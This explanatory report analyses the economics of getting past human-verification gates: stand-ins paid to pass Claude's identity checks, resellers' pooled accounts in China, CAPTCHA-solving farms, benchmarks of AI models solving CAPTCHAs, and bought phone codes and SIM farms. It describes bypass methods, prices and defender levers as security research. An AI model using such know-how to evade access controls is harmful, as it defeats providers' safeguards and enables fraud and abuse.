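# Identity and liveness checks on frontier AI models, and the people hired to pass them

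## What the checks test, and how to price getting past them

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, asks some of its users to prove who they are. They need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie with a phone. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* sets out these requirements and names Persona as the outside firm that collects the images. In Russia, where Claude is not officially available, intermediaries charge users 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to have someone else supply both the document and the face, according to Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026), which relays the findings of the Telegram channel Baza. The intermediaries recruit citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan at building sites and other workplaces and pay them a small fee. The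 check can work correctly and still miss this, because the document is genuine and matches the live face, but a different person then types the prompts.

A check of this kind is a human-verification gate, which a user must pass to get access. It tests whether someone is human, is a unique person, or is a particular person. Websites have used simple gates for decades, and AI companies have more recently adopted strict ones. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* notes that Persona also supplies biometric age checks for OpenAI's ChatGPT. A rented human is anyone who takes money to pass a gate for somebody else. The workers in the Russian case are stand-ins, meaning rented humans who lend a real face and identity document to an account that others will use.

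A check that people can pay to get past may still be worth having, because the cost keeps some of them out. How many it keeps out depends on the bypass cost, which is the cost of getting past the check per account or per day of use, including failed attempts and closed accounts. If a company lists an identity check in its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low), the argument is only as reliable as the company's estimate of who can afford to bypass the check.

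### What a gate can test

The least demanding checks test only whether a human is present. For a long time the usual one was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle, often made of distorted letters, meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that AI systems can now solve such puzzles. A liveness check uses a camera and is meant to establish that a live person, not a photo, mask or generated video, is in front of the lens. Adler and colleagues doubt some of these checks too, because software can increasingly mimic the head movements an examiner might request on a video call. Even a perfect test of presence would not stop the same person from passing it again a minute later for another account.

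Stopping that requires a uniqueness test, which checks whether a person already has an account. In computer science, a Sybil attack is one actor using many identities to manipulate a system. The proposed defence is proof of personhood, a credential meant to be issued only once to each person, with or without a name attached. Adler and colleagues favour a version in which an issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential, and the holder can prove to a website that they have one without revealing who they are. They want several issuers, to protect privacy, so a person could hold a handful of credentials but not thousands.

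Banks have to go further and find out who the customer is, under rules known as know-your-customer, or KYC, a term now also used for similar checks elsewhere. American law requires a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this requirement and suggests that AI developers could vet users of risky capabilities in a similar way. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the American standards agency, divide the work into steps. Resolution determines that the claimed identity belongs to only one person among those the service deals with, validation confirms that the documents are genuine, and verification confirms that the applicant is the person to whom they were issued. Commercial checks often add more. *Zero-to-One IDV* (2025), an overview of the technology,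 lists comparison with sanctions lists and analysis of the applicant's device and behaviour.

Proof of identity doesn't show why someone wants access, and NIST expressly leaves it to others to decide whether a person is entitled to a service. Checking whether someone has a good reason for access takes a separate test, and biology has a working model. American guidance recommends that companies which make DNA to order confirm that a customer is "a legitimate member of the scientific community". Several proposals would apply this approach to AI. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) would accept an ordinary identity service for moderately risky material and require a professional certification for the most dangerous. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving cyber defenders a head start, would have applicants describe their intended use. The developer would then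 investigate the organisation and, where needed, the staff who would get access. These are forms of tiered access, a policy that gives more capability, or fewer refusals, to users who have passed stricter checks.

None of these tests establishes who uses the account afterwards. Each test happens at one moment, but the account lasts for weeks or years. A password, a security key or a logged-in phone links later sessions to the person who passed the check, and the owner can hand over any of these. *Asymmetry by Design* calls for hardware keys at each log-in, which is sensible against thieves, but a key proves only that somebody has it. The threats named in NIST's definitions of its three assurance levels include automated sign-ups, synthetic identities, forged or stolen documents, and owners who have been tricked, but not a willing owner with a genuine passport.

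Adler and colleagues anticipated this problem in their own proposal. They wrote that if people can lend credentials secretly, "authentication farms" may emerge, in which people verify themselves to a service and then pass the account to an AI-powered user. They propose letting credentials expire or making holders authenticate again at intervals. That helps, though each new check shows only that the owner was available that day.

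### Three ways of hiring a human

The cheapest arrangement is to pay per puzzle solved. A program that encounters a CAPTCHA sends it to a person to solve, then continues. Adler and colleagues put the price at a fraction of a cent. The solver doesn't provide a name or face and can solve puzzles all day, so this arrangement suits checks that test for little more than a person's presence.

When a check tests uniqueness or identity, the buyer needs an account that someone else has verified. The buyer then pays per account, and the price has to cover what a person charges to attach their own face and identity documents to a stranger's conduct, plus the recruiter's cut. Such sellers are not unique to AI. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on adult websites in Europe, lists among the adversaries it considers an organised black-market supplier who offers already-verified accounts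 and, in some cases, real people's credentials.

Some checks require the hired person to work for longer. On a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found an advertisement for a native English speaker to represent somebody else's professional profile in every job interview and in daily messages to the team. The advertisement offered $60 an hour for an estimated 30 hours, or $1,800. An employer who talks to a new colleague every day is in effect repeating the identity check, so the impostor has to pay a wage instead of a one-time fee.

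The remaining option is to buy use of a reseller's pool of accounts, so that the customer never has to take the checks. In China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude, this is usually done through a transfer station, a reseller's server that passes many customers' requests to an AI model through accounts the reseller controls. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a supply chain in which merchants obtain accounts in bulk, sometimes by recruiting real people in poorer countries to pass the identity check, and the transfer station's operator replaces accounts as Anthropic closes them. Anthropic sees the network address of the reseller's server, not the customer's. Customers of a pool may not even notice when the provider closes an account, whereas someone who bought a single verified account would lose their access.

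### What a day of access costs

These arrangements have prices in different units, and comparing them takes a common one. Let p be the price of one attempt at the gate and s the chance that an attempt yields a working account. A buyer then needs 1/s attempts on average, so a working account costs p/s. Let L be the average account lifetime in days, that is, how long an account works before the provider closes it. A buyer who replaces every closed account pays, in the long run:

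cost per account-day = p / (s × L)

If n people share the account, each pays 1/n of that.

In an invented example, an attempt costs $60, four in five attempts succeed, and accounts last 30 days on average. A working account then costs $60 / 0.8 = $75, or $75 / 30 = $2.50 a day. Twenty people sharing it would each pay 12.5 cents a day.

Some sellers charge only for accounts that work. Their advertised price is already p/s, so dividing by s again would count the failures twice. The formula leaves out the subscription because an honest user pays it too, but an early closure can turn part of it into a bypass cost. If the provider closes an account ten days into a $200 monthly plan and refunds nothing, the buyer loses about $133 of prepaid use, more than twice the price of the attempt. Sharing is also less of a bargain than it looks at 12.5 cents, because AI subscriptions usually limit use and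 each of the 20 people gets about a twentieth of the allowance. People who each want a little access save a great deal by sharing, but someone who wants the full allowance saves nothing.

A defender can change all four quantities, but it has more control over some than others. The price p depends mostly on wages and the number of people willing to sell, neither of which an AI company sets. A company can raise p indirectly by demanding something scarcer or more troublesome, such as the supervised, in-person session that NIST requires at its highest level. Limiting each person to one account also tends to raise p, because the seller has to find a new stand-in each time an account is closed.

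A better check should lower s for forged documents and generated faces. A stand-in, however, has a real face and a real document, so a check strict enough to turn away many stand-ins would probably turn away many honest applicants too. Honest people already fail because of problems such as a blurred photo or an expired card, which is why Anthropic allows several attempts.

The remaining terms, L and n, depend on what the company does after someone passes the checks. If it notices that an account has changed hands and closes it after three days instead of 30, the cost in the example rises from $2.50 a day to $25. No plausible improvement in the camera check raises the cost as much. Limits on how much one account may do, or from how many places at once, reduce the number of people who can usefully share it. An account with 20 users also behaves less like one person and is presumably easier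 to spot, so raising n may shorten L. The drawback, as before, is that the company may mistakenly close the accounts of honest users who travel, share a computer or keep odd hours.

### Three buyers

How much a given price deters buyers depends on who is paying it. One kind of buyer, the bulk operator, needs thousands of accounts to resell access, send spam or copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Qian cites a February 2026 Anthropic report of a single network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. If a puzzle were the only obstacle, solving 20,000 of them would cost $200, even at a full cent each. With a stand-in for every account, at the invented prices above, the same network would cost $1.5 million to set up and $50,000 a day to run. Every term in the formula matters to the bulk operator, who may also run out of people to hire.

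The ordinary excluded user wants only what others get by subscribing, but is shut out by location or age. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists sign-up from an unsupported country and underage use among the reasons Anthropic may ban an account after verification. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they were suspended after identity checks, although Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the cause. At $2.50 a day, access costs $75 a month, which a professional programmer might pay but a schoolchild mostly could not. Both could afford a one-twentieth share at $3.75 a month. These users will pay only so much because, as Forrester observes, they can also move to a provider that does not check or run their own model.

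Some buyers need only one account for one harmful purpose. Qian argues that the ways a blocked developer gets round the controls are structurally the same as those a terrorist might use to reach a frontier model unobserved. The economics differ, though, because a buyer whose task takes a day pays only p/s, or $75 in the example, whatever the cost per account-day. Cutting the account lifetime from 30 days to three multiplies the bulk operator's costs by ten but doesn't change this buyer's. Even a price of $750 would not put off many people who were set on a serious crime. They might worry more that the intermediary and the stand-in could become witnesses, or that the provider would notice the harmful request. A test of good reason could also hinder them. A labourer from a building site can supply a passport and a face but not a post at a virology laboratory, and the few people who hold such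 posts are easy to trace and have careers to lose.

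## CAPTCHA-solving services

Workers have solved CAPTCHAs for money since at least 2006, when the security company Symantec described an advertisement for a full-time solver. Within a few years anyone could buy answers by the thousand from a public website. For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought answers from eight services, signed up as workers on two of the job sites that supplied them, and interviewed the owner of a successful service, whom they call Mr E.

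### How the business works

A program registering Gmail accounts in bulk might send each CAPTCHA image to a retailer that charges $2 per thousand answers. The retailer passes the image to a separate job site, where a worker types the letters for $1 per thousand. The retailer then returns the answer to the program, which enters it in Google's form. Customers pay in advance, usually for at least 1,000 answers, and connect their programs to the service through an API.

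Half of Mr E's revenue was profit, and about 10% went to servers and bandwidth. The rest went to the workers and to the makers of spamming software, who brought in most of his revenue by building his service into their products. Some such partnerships allowed much higher prices. One program for creating accounts had a built-in solver that cost over $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs, until an independent programmer wrote a plug-in that connected the program to the $2 service instead.

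Wages fell too. Employers often offered as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007, but only $1.50 by mid-2008, and 75 cents was common by 2010. Over the same years they moved their recruiting from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. The two job sites the researchers joined paid between 50 cents and $1 per thousand. A worker who takes 12 seconds a puzzle solves 300 an hour and earns between 15 and 30 cents. The 100 best-paid workers on one site averaged $106.31 a month at the start of December 2009 and $47.32 at the start of January, after a cut in bonuses. Motoyama and colleagues compare these earnings to those of low-paid textile workers in Asia.

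### Speed, accuracy and capacity in 2010

The eight services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand puzzles. For about five months, the researchers sent each service a puzzle every five minutes, using 26 kinds from popular websites. They never used the answers to open an account. Two of the more expensive services shut down during the study. The researchers treated the most common answer across the services as correct, but it was wrong for just over 8% of the puzzles they checked by hand.

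Seven of the services answered 86% to 89% of puzzles correctly, and the eighth about 80%. The median answer took 14 seconds, and three-quarters arrived within 20. Price made little difference to accuracy or speed. The $20 service had an error rate of 11.3% and a median response time of 9.4 seconds, compared with 12.4% and 9.6 seconds for a service with a list price of $1, which the researchers used at its $2 priority rate. Error rates varied more by type of puzzle, from about 5% for PayPal's to 57% for those of the Chinese video site Youku, possibly because few workers had seen Youku's puzzles before.

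Late answers are useless to a customer whose target website sets a time limit. The researchers give the example of a service that charges $2 per thousand answers and returns 70% of them correctly within 30 seconds. Its effective price is $2 / 0.7 = $2.86 per thousand usable answers. This is an upper bound, because customers had to pay for late answers but not for wrong ones.

To measure capacity, the researchers sent bursts of puzzles to five services. The largest solved between 27 and 41 a second and turned away very little work, so it must have had at least 400 to 500 people working at the time. Two others solved 14 or 15 a second. Answers took about five seconds longer at busy hours but were no less accurate, and customers could pay more to be served first. One late afternoon the $2 service solved eight puzzles a second at its normal price and 18 a second a few minutes later, when the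 researchers bid $5. The paper puts the capacity of the whole industry at around a million puzzles a day.

The researchers used custom CAPTCHAs to find out where the workers were. One set showed numbers spelled out in 21 languages, including Klingon as a control, and workers had to type the digits. They did best in English and Chinese, and smaller groups could read Russian, Tamil or Hindi. Another set asked workers, in 14 languages, for the current time. Most retyped the question, but 1,583 gave a recognisable time. Of those times, 78% matched China's time zone, 6% India's and 3% Eastern Europe's.

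Unfamiliar puzzles slowed the services down but did not stop them. The researchers made their own version of Asirra, a puzzle that asks people to pick out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs, and submitted it to the services for 12 days without warning. Workers at the $20 service solved 40% on average and improved over time. The next best service solved 20%, and most of the others less than 7%. Microsoft had put the real Asirra on one of its websites in December 2009. Five weeks later the $2 service began offering to solve it for $4 per thousand, and its workers solved nearly half of the researchers' puzzles, in a median time of 39 seconds. A website that invented a new kind of puzzle could therefore expect about a month before a service offered to solve it, at a somewhat higher price than for familiar puzzles.

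### The CAPTCHA as an economic barrier

Motoyama and colleagues argue that whether CAPTCHAs work depends on what one expects of them. In 2010, CAPTCHAs still distinguished people from software quite well, but they did not keep automated programs out, since the programs' operators could buy a million answers for as little as $1,000. CAPTCHAs did reduce every abuser's profit by a small, fixed amount. Motoyama and colleagues think a CAPTCHA should be judged by whether that amount is more than the abuser can earn.

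Their example is spam, for which an earlier study had estimated that each email advertising pharmaceuticals earned its sender about $0.00001. If a CAPTCHA costs $0.001 to solve, a new email account pays for itself after 100 messages, and the spammer loses money if the provider closes the account before then. The CAPTCHA therefore gives the provider time to spot suspicious accounts and reserve more expensive defences for them, such as a code sent by text message. As the price of solving a CAPTCHA falls, the provider has to use those defences sooner.

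The paper warns that its revenue estimate comes from a single study of a different kind of spam, so the figure of 100 messages is only illustrative. The reasoning still explains who stayed in the market. Mr E had thousands of customers, but between five and ten of them generated 75% of his traffic. They were presumably efficient enough to treat CAPTCHAs as a running cost.

### From human pools to AI solvers

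Software could already solve some CAPTCHAs in 2010, but it was rarely profitable. Motoyama and colleagues suppose that a program for one new kind of puzzle costs $10,000 to write and succeeds 30% of the time. If human workers charged 50 cents per thousand puzzles solved, the program would have to solve 20 million, in more than 65 million attempts, to recover its cost. Websites could change their puzzles long before that. Mr E, who had tried such programs, told the researchers that using them was "a big waste of time."

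The prices that later sources report have stayed remarkably close to those of 2010:

| Year | Pay to workers, per 1,000 | Price to customers, per 1,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.50 to $1 | $1 to $20, commonly $2 | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2023 | $0.26 for text, $1 for images | | *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) |
| 2023 | | $1 to $4 | Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *C-FRAME* |
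| 2026 | | $1 to $4 | *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) |
| November 2026 | | $0.50 to $1 for simple images, $2 to $3 for common types, $5 to $10 for the hardest | AIMultiple |

The last row has the weakest source. AIMultiple, a commercial website that compares software, lists advertised prices and did not buy answers to test them. Its table and text also don't always agree. For one product, the table gives a price per thousand, but the text describes software that customers usually buy under a licence. Still, its figures overlap with the $1 to $4 that *ThermoCAPTCHA* cites from other work. The 2023 wage figures also need some caution because they come from the services' own published statistics.

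CAPTCHA-solving services have changed more in their use of AI than in their prices. In 2023, *How Secure is Your Website?* examined five sellers and found that four advertised fully human solving as a selling point. Of the six dedicated solving products on AIMultiple's 2026 list, four combine people with AI and two rely on AI. The mixed services tend to send unusual or custom images to people and standard types to software. The AI products are the cheapest, starting at 60 to 80 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs, compared with $1 in 2010. AIMultiple does not estimate what share of answers still comes from people.

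Software had matched the farms some years before. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) reports sending 500 picture puzzles to each of five human solving services. The paper's program was about as accurate as the services and more than 3.5 times as fast as the quickest one, at almost no running cost. But it could solve only one family of puzzles, so it had the same commercial weakness as the programs of 2010.

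### People and AI models against current puzzles

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, measured how quickly and accurately people solved CAPTCHAs just before general-purpose AI models learned to solve them. They paid 1,400 people on Amazon's crowdworking site to solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use. Ticking an "I'm not a robot" box took 3 to 5 seconds on average, distorted text took 9 to 15, and picture grids took 15 to 32, depending on the brand and difficulty. Accuracy on the picture grids ranged from 71% to 82%. People who thought they were testing a sign-up form took up to 57.5% longer than people who knew the study was about CAPTCHAs. In a follow-up study, 30% of participants quit before finishing.

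Searles and colleagues compared these results with the best published results for software. Software was at least as accurate on every type of CAPTCHA for which they had both figures, and it was usually faster. On distorted text, for example, programs reached 99.8% accuracy in under a second. The comparison is rough because the software figures came from older papers by other groups, which had used different puzzles.

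By late 2025 an attacker no longer needed a special program to solve some types of CAPTCHA. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 378 puzzles of 18 types. The models reliably solved puzzles that mainly require recognizing what is in a picture, at about the cost and speed of a human solver. They did badly when the answer depended on an exact position, the order of several clicks, or counting objects in a cluttered image. The researchers then rebuilt one of the easy types to require counting and precise placement, and the success rate of leading models fell from over 95% to zero.

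That sort of advantage may not last. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser, where the model had to drag and click for itself. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90%. It scored above 96% on eight of the ten types, including sliders and jigsaws that require exact placement, but only 55.5% on clicking icons in order and 63% on rearranging a board. GPT-5.4 averaged 70%, and the three weakest models scored between 9% and 20%. Success rates fell when the researchers surrounded the puzzle with distracting content, and fell again when they also checked that the model's movements matched its answer. Live CAPTCHAs run similar checks, so Opus 4.6 would probably have scored below 90% on a real website. However, the companies behind the leading models have since released stronger ones.

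These results show that websites have lost the economic advantage they had in 2010. Attackers then had to spend $10,000 on a new program for each new puzzle, and the next redesign would make that program worthless. Other users have already paid for the development of a general-purpose model, which can attempt a new puzzle on the day it appears, so a redesign no longer forces attackers to pay for new software.

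### What buyers wanted

In 2010 researchers could only guess which website a puzzle came from by its appearance. With newer CAPTCHAs they can identify the target, because a farm has to tell its workers' software which web page the customer is attacking. Nguyen and colleagues used this to run the largest survey of the market's customers. They registered four worker accounts at two farms and recorded the requests that arrived over 92 days in 2023. They made each puzzle fail on their side, so they solved none and put no money into the trade.

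The researchers counted 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 websites, which they linked to 58 countries. More than three-quarters were for spam and scams, mostly the mass creation of accounts. Twitter received about 255,000 requests, or 60% of the total. Microsoft's email service and the children's game platform Roblox came next, and OpenAI was fourth with 9,980. The researchers classify the OpenAI requests as "offer abuse", which often means opening many accounts to collect free trials or promotions. At $4 per 1,000 answers, the top of the price range, the OpenAI requests would have cost about $40 in total.

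Buyers in the smaller categories wanted concert tickets, visa appointments, driving tests, pirated films and public records from government websites in 11 countries. Requests for tickets to Taylor Swift's concerts in Brazil arrived exactly when sales opened. Other buyers filed claims in class-action settlements shortly before the deadline. The study found only seven requests aimed at academic surveys, but one of the research groups warned about them replied that bots had brought its survey to a complete halt, which suggests that a few purchases can do a lot of damage to a small target.

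The survey covers only two farms, and Nguyen and colleagues could not see which attempts succeeded. It also leaves out anyone already using software instead of human solvers. It is good evidence of what people bought human answers for in 2023, but weaker evidence of how much abuse CAPTCHAs let through.

### Slowing attackers and scoring visitors

A defender of CAPTCHAs could accept all of this and reply that the puzzle still slows attackers down and gives the website useful information about them.

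The delay does little to slow bulk registration. If each answer takes 14 seconds, a program that runs 100 registrations in parallel still completes about seven a second. The delay matters mainly in a race to buy something scarce, such as concert tickets. Tougher settings do cause failures. AIMultiple sent 100 requests through each of four commercial tools to a page where the security company Cloudflare challenged every visit. Three of the tools each got 67 requests through, and the fourth got 11. This was a small test on a single page, but a success rate of two in three raises the cost of each success by only half.

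The case for risk scores is stronger. Products such as Google's reCAPTCHA v3 can work without a puzzle by tracking how a visitor behaves on the page and giving the website a score. Farms make this method less effective because the behaviour comes from a real person, and Nguyen and colleagues add that buyer and worker can cooperate to look like a single visitor. *ThermoCAPTCHA* attributes the problem to a gap in the design. When someone passes, the website receives a digital token that isn't tied to the device they used. Tying the two together cryptographically would make it harder to hand puzzles to distant workers, but it would not by itself stop an AI model running on the buyer's own machine.

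Scoring seems to raise the price of solving a CAPTCHA at least fivefold, though only to around half a cent. *How Secure is Your Website?* reports that workers whom Google's system rated highly cost more to hire. On AIMultiple's list, one large seller charges $5 or more per thousand for score-based CAPTCHAs, compared with 50 cents to $1 for simple image ones.

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2025) go further in *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study*, concluding that reCAPTCHA v2, which combines a tick box with picture puzzles, offers no real security and should be withdrawn. For 13 months they timed more than 3,600 people at an American university who were opening accounts or recovering passwords and did not know about the study. Passing took 3.53 seconds on average. At $7.50 an hour, the paper's figure for the minimum wage, that is about 0.7 cents of an honest person's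 time, more than twice what a buyer pays per solution at $3 per thousand. This is a serious objection to treating CAPTCHAs as a cost imposed on abusers. However, the attacks they cite as evidence of weak security date from 2020 or earlier, and Google may well have fixed some of the weaknesses.

CAPTCHA companies could also learn more from the farms than they appear to now. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such a company could pose as a worker and send back marked tokens. When a customer presented one, the website would know that the visitor had bought the answer, and could learn to recognise similar traffic. Representatives of three CAPTCHA providers discussed the findings with the researchers, and one was interested in using the data to train its detection systems. The method depends on farms that use human workers, so it will catch fewer buyers as they move to AI.

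### The price per account

If a website asks for one CAPTCHA at sign-up, solving the common types at $2 to $3 per thousand adds 0.2 to 0.3 cents to the price of an account. In the worst case for the buyer, where puzzles cost $10 per thousand, half the answers fail and there are no refunds, it adds 2 cents. At these prices, closing accounts sooner makes little difference, though it would be very effective against accounts that need a stand-in. A provider that shut every account after one hour would force the buyer to open 24 a day, which would cost 48 cents in the worst case and about 7 cents at $3 per thousand.

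CAPTCHAs still keep out people who earn less than a fraction of a cent from each account, such as someone posting advertisements in the comments of little-read blogs. Access to a capable AI model is worth far more. Even a $1 free trial is worth 50 times the worst-case cost of solving the puzzle.

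## Phone codes, bulk accounts and click farms

Because solving a CAPTCHA adds at most two cents to the price of an account, many platforms also ask new users for a phone number. The platform texts a code to the number, and the user types it into the sign-up form. *Can You Rely on OTPs?*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes this as the default check for many online services, which rely on it to limit each person to one account per phone. (An OTP, or one-time password, is the texted code.) The check costs nothing extra for people who already own a phone, but someone who wants 1,000 accounts has to pay for 1,000 numbers.

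Each platform counts only its own accounts, so a number that has received a code from Facebook can still receive one from Uber or Amazon. Sellers exploit this with SIM farms, collections of hundreds or thousands of SIM cards that receive codes for customers elsewhere. Anton Dek, who studies the market, says in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* that one card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the cost of the card from codes for popular apps, then profit from the rest. If a farm buys a card for $5 and sells one code from it for each of 100 platforms, the card adds five cents to the cost of each account, even when every platform allows only one account per number.

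### Twitter accounts for four cents

In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues studied the sale of Twitter accounts before Twitter required a phone number. With Twitter's permission, they bought 121,027 accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013. The merchants charged between 1 and 20 cents per account, with a median of 4 cents, and filled 70% of orders within a day. Prices were steady, and no merchant raised them by more than 3 cents.

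Eight merchants tried to sell the researchers a total of 3,317 duplicate accounts, and one offered the same 1,000 accounts three times. Merchants resold about 6% of the accounts to someone else, usually within five days.

Accounts that had passed extra checks cost more. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost 4.7 cents on average, and those without one cost 3 cents. A verified phone number made a much bigger difference. Merchants advertised Facebook accounts at 10 cents without one and 45 cents to $1.50 with one, although the researchers had no permission to buy these and could not tell whether the offers were genuine. Other sellers advertised phone codes alone, at 10 to 15 cents each for an order of 100,000 and 25 cents each for smaller orders.

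By the time of the analysis, Twitter had suspended only 8% of the accounts that the researchers bought and left unused. Its systems looked for misbehaviour, such as posting spam links, and accounts in a merchant's stock had not done anything yet. Merchants held accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them, and many advertised their accounts' age, since Twitter needed stronger evidence to close older ones.

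The researchers then helped Twitter remove the merchants' accounts. They used the accounts they had bought to train a program that recognised traces of the merchants' sign-up software, such as patterns in the account names, and applied it to a year of registrations. Twitter suspended the several million accounts it identified. Only 0.08% of the account holders appealed, and Twitter judged 93% of those appeals to be fraudulent. If every wrongly suspended user appealed, about six in every 100,000 suspensions were mistakes.

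Immediately afterwards, Thomas and colleagues ordered 14,067 accounts from the ten merchants they thought had the largest stocks. Twitter had already suspended 90% of them. "All of the stock got suspended," one merchant wrote when the researchers asked for replacements. Advertised prices hardly changed, but with only one account in ten working, a 4-cent account effectively cost 40 cents. Two weeks later the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, of which Twitter had suspended 54%, so a working account cost just under 9 cents. The effective price fell so quickly because Twitter had suspended the merchants' existing accounts without making new ones any harder to open.

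Thomas and colleagues estimate that the merchants took in only $127,000 to $459,000 from Twitter accounts in a year, while earlier studies had put the revenue of some spam and fake antivirus businesses in the tens of millions of dollars. Buyers like these could have paid several times as much for accounts and stayed in business.

### Google closes a loophole

For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), some of the same researchers bought 4,695 Google accounts that had passed a phone check and examined another 300,000 with Google's help. The accompanying slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues), list prices of $85 to $500 per thousand accounts. All 2,217 accounts in the first round of purchases worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month.

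If Google closed accounts at a constant rate, a 68% loss in 30 days implies an average lifetime of about 26 days. An account bought for 15 cents would cost about 0.6 cents a day. That is still very cheap, but closures now made up a significant part of the price, unlike with Twitter's dormant accounts.

During the study, the price of phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30% to 40%, although merchants who charged more than 15 cents kept their prices up. Merchants had found free internet phone services that gave a number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA. They could combine several services to get as many as 25 Google accounts from a single CAPTCHA. From October to January, 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled had been created this way.

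In January Google blocked phone numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It also set a limit of one account per number for other known internet phone services and some Indian and Indonesian mobile carriers. Account prices returned to their earlier level. When the researchers bought 2,478 more accounts in April, the share that depended on the most abused carrier had dropped from 80% to 12%. But the merchants had found some internet phone services that the researchers had not seen before, and were using each number as many times as Google allowed.

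Google could not refuse every carrier that merchants used without shutting out legitimate users, who held 41% of accounts at the worst carrier and over 90% at most of the other heavily abused ones. A complete ban on internet numbers would not have ended the trade either, because SIM cards sold in bulk for 14 to 42 cents each, and people offered to receive codes on their own phones for about 20 cents a message. Many of these phones were in the same countries as the CAPTCHA workers. Like those workers, the people receiving codes were paid to help pass a check, but they only had to supply a working phone for a few minutes.

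Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues conclude from the fall in prices that a platform should watch the black market for its own accounts. A sudden drop suggests that sellers have found a cheaper way to get past its checks, and the platform may learn of this from the price before its own systems detect it.

### What a code costs now

According to Trend Micro, newer services sell only the code, and customers open the accounts themselves. At least one of these services used thousands of infected Android phones, whose owners were not paid and did not know their numbers were being sold. Public websites also offer numbers that anyone can use for free, but platforms can look these up and block them. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) followed 17,141 such numbers on 29 websites for a year and collected more than 70 million messages.

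The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks paid services' daily prices for codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The platforms include OpenAI, banks, dating apps and cryptocurrency exchanges. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the index. The team found 17 sellers, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and uses four at any one time to calculate the index. A program collects each seller's price and stock for every combination of country and platform. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, combinations with more codes in stock count for more in the averages.

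These were the average prices of a code from July 2024 to July 2025, by the country of the phone number:

| Country | Average price per code |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Prices also varied by platform. The worldwide average was 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, and 12 cents for Amazon, but 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The American and British averages are close to the 10 to 25 cents that sellers advertised in 2012 and 2013, so code prices, like CAPTCHA prices, have changed little in more than a decade.

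Phone codes for 20,000 accounts would cost $5,200 at the average American price, compared with $200 for the same number of CAPTCHAs at a full cent each. The codes would still be a small expense for anyone able to use 20,000 accounts.

The index weights sellers' asking prices by the stock they claim to have, so a seller who exaggerates its stock can distort an average. The researchers therefore bought some codes to test them. When they tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large seller worked in only 21% of attempts, while those from another worked in more than 90%. If both sellers charged the American average of 26 cents and gave no refunds, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first and at most 29 cents from the second.

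Dek attributes much of the difference to the type of number. Companies that supply businesses with phone numbers sell virtual ones cheaply by the thousand, but these often carry data that identifies the supplier, and many platforms now refuse them. A number on an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's, but the seller has to buy the card and run a large bank of phones. Some platforms also ban the buyer's network address after failed attempts.

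### Why Japan costs sixty times as much as Russia

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. National wealth can't be the main reason, since American and British codes are nearly as cheap as Russian ones. Because both countries have expensive cards and identity rules, the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

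Two police investigations in India suggest that identity checks on SIM cards are only as reliable as the shops that carry them out. In Ahmedabad, police allege that a sales agent for several phone companies misused customers' fingerprints to activate cards in their names without their knowledge, according to The Pioneer's *Ahmedabad 'boss scam' probe uncovers 4,500 SIM cards, links to China, Pakistan* (2026). Apraj (2026), in *Mumbai Cyber Crime*, reports a similar allegation against SIM sellers who earned a commission on each card. The records for each card would have shown a real customer and that customer's fingerprint. Someone who wants a card in another person's name would therefore only have to pay what a dishonest shop assistant charges, which may not be much.

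A high national price also protects a platform only if buyers need a number from that country. Jon Roozenbeek, who led the study with Dek, points out that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing. If a platform accepts numbers from everywhere, buyers can use the cheapest in the world. A company that refuses numbers from countries it does not serve can raise that minimum price, but not by much if it serves Britain and the United States.

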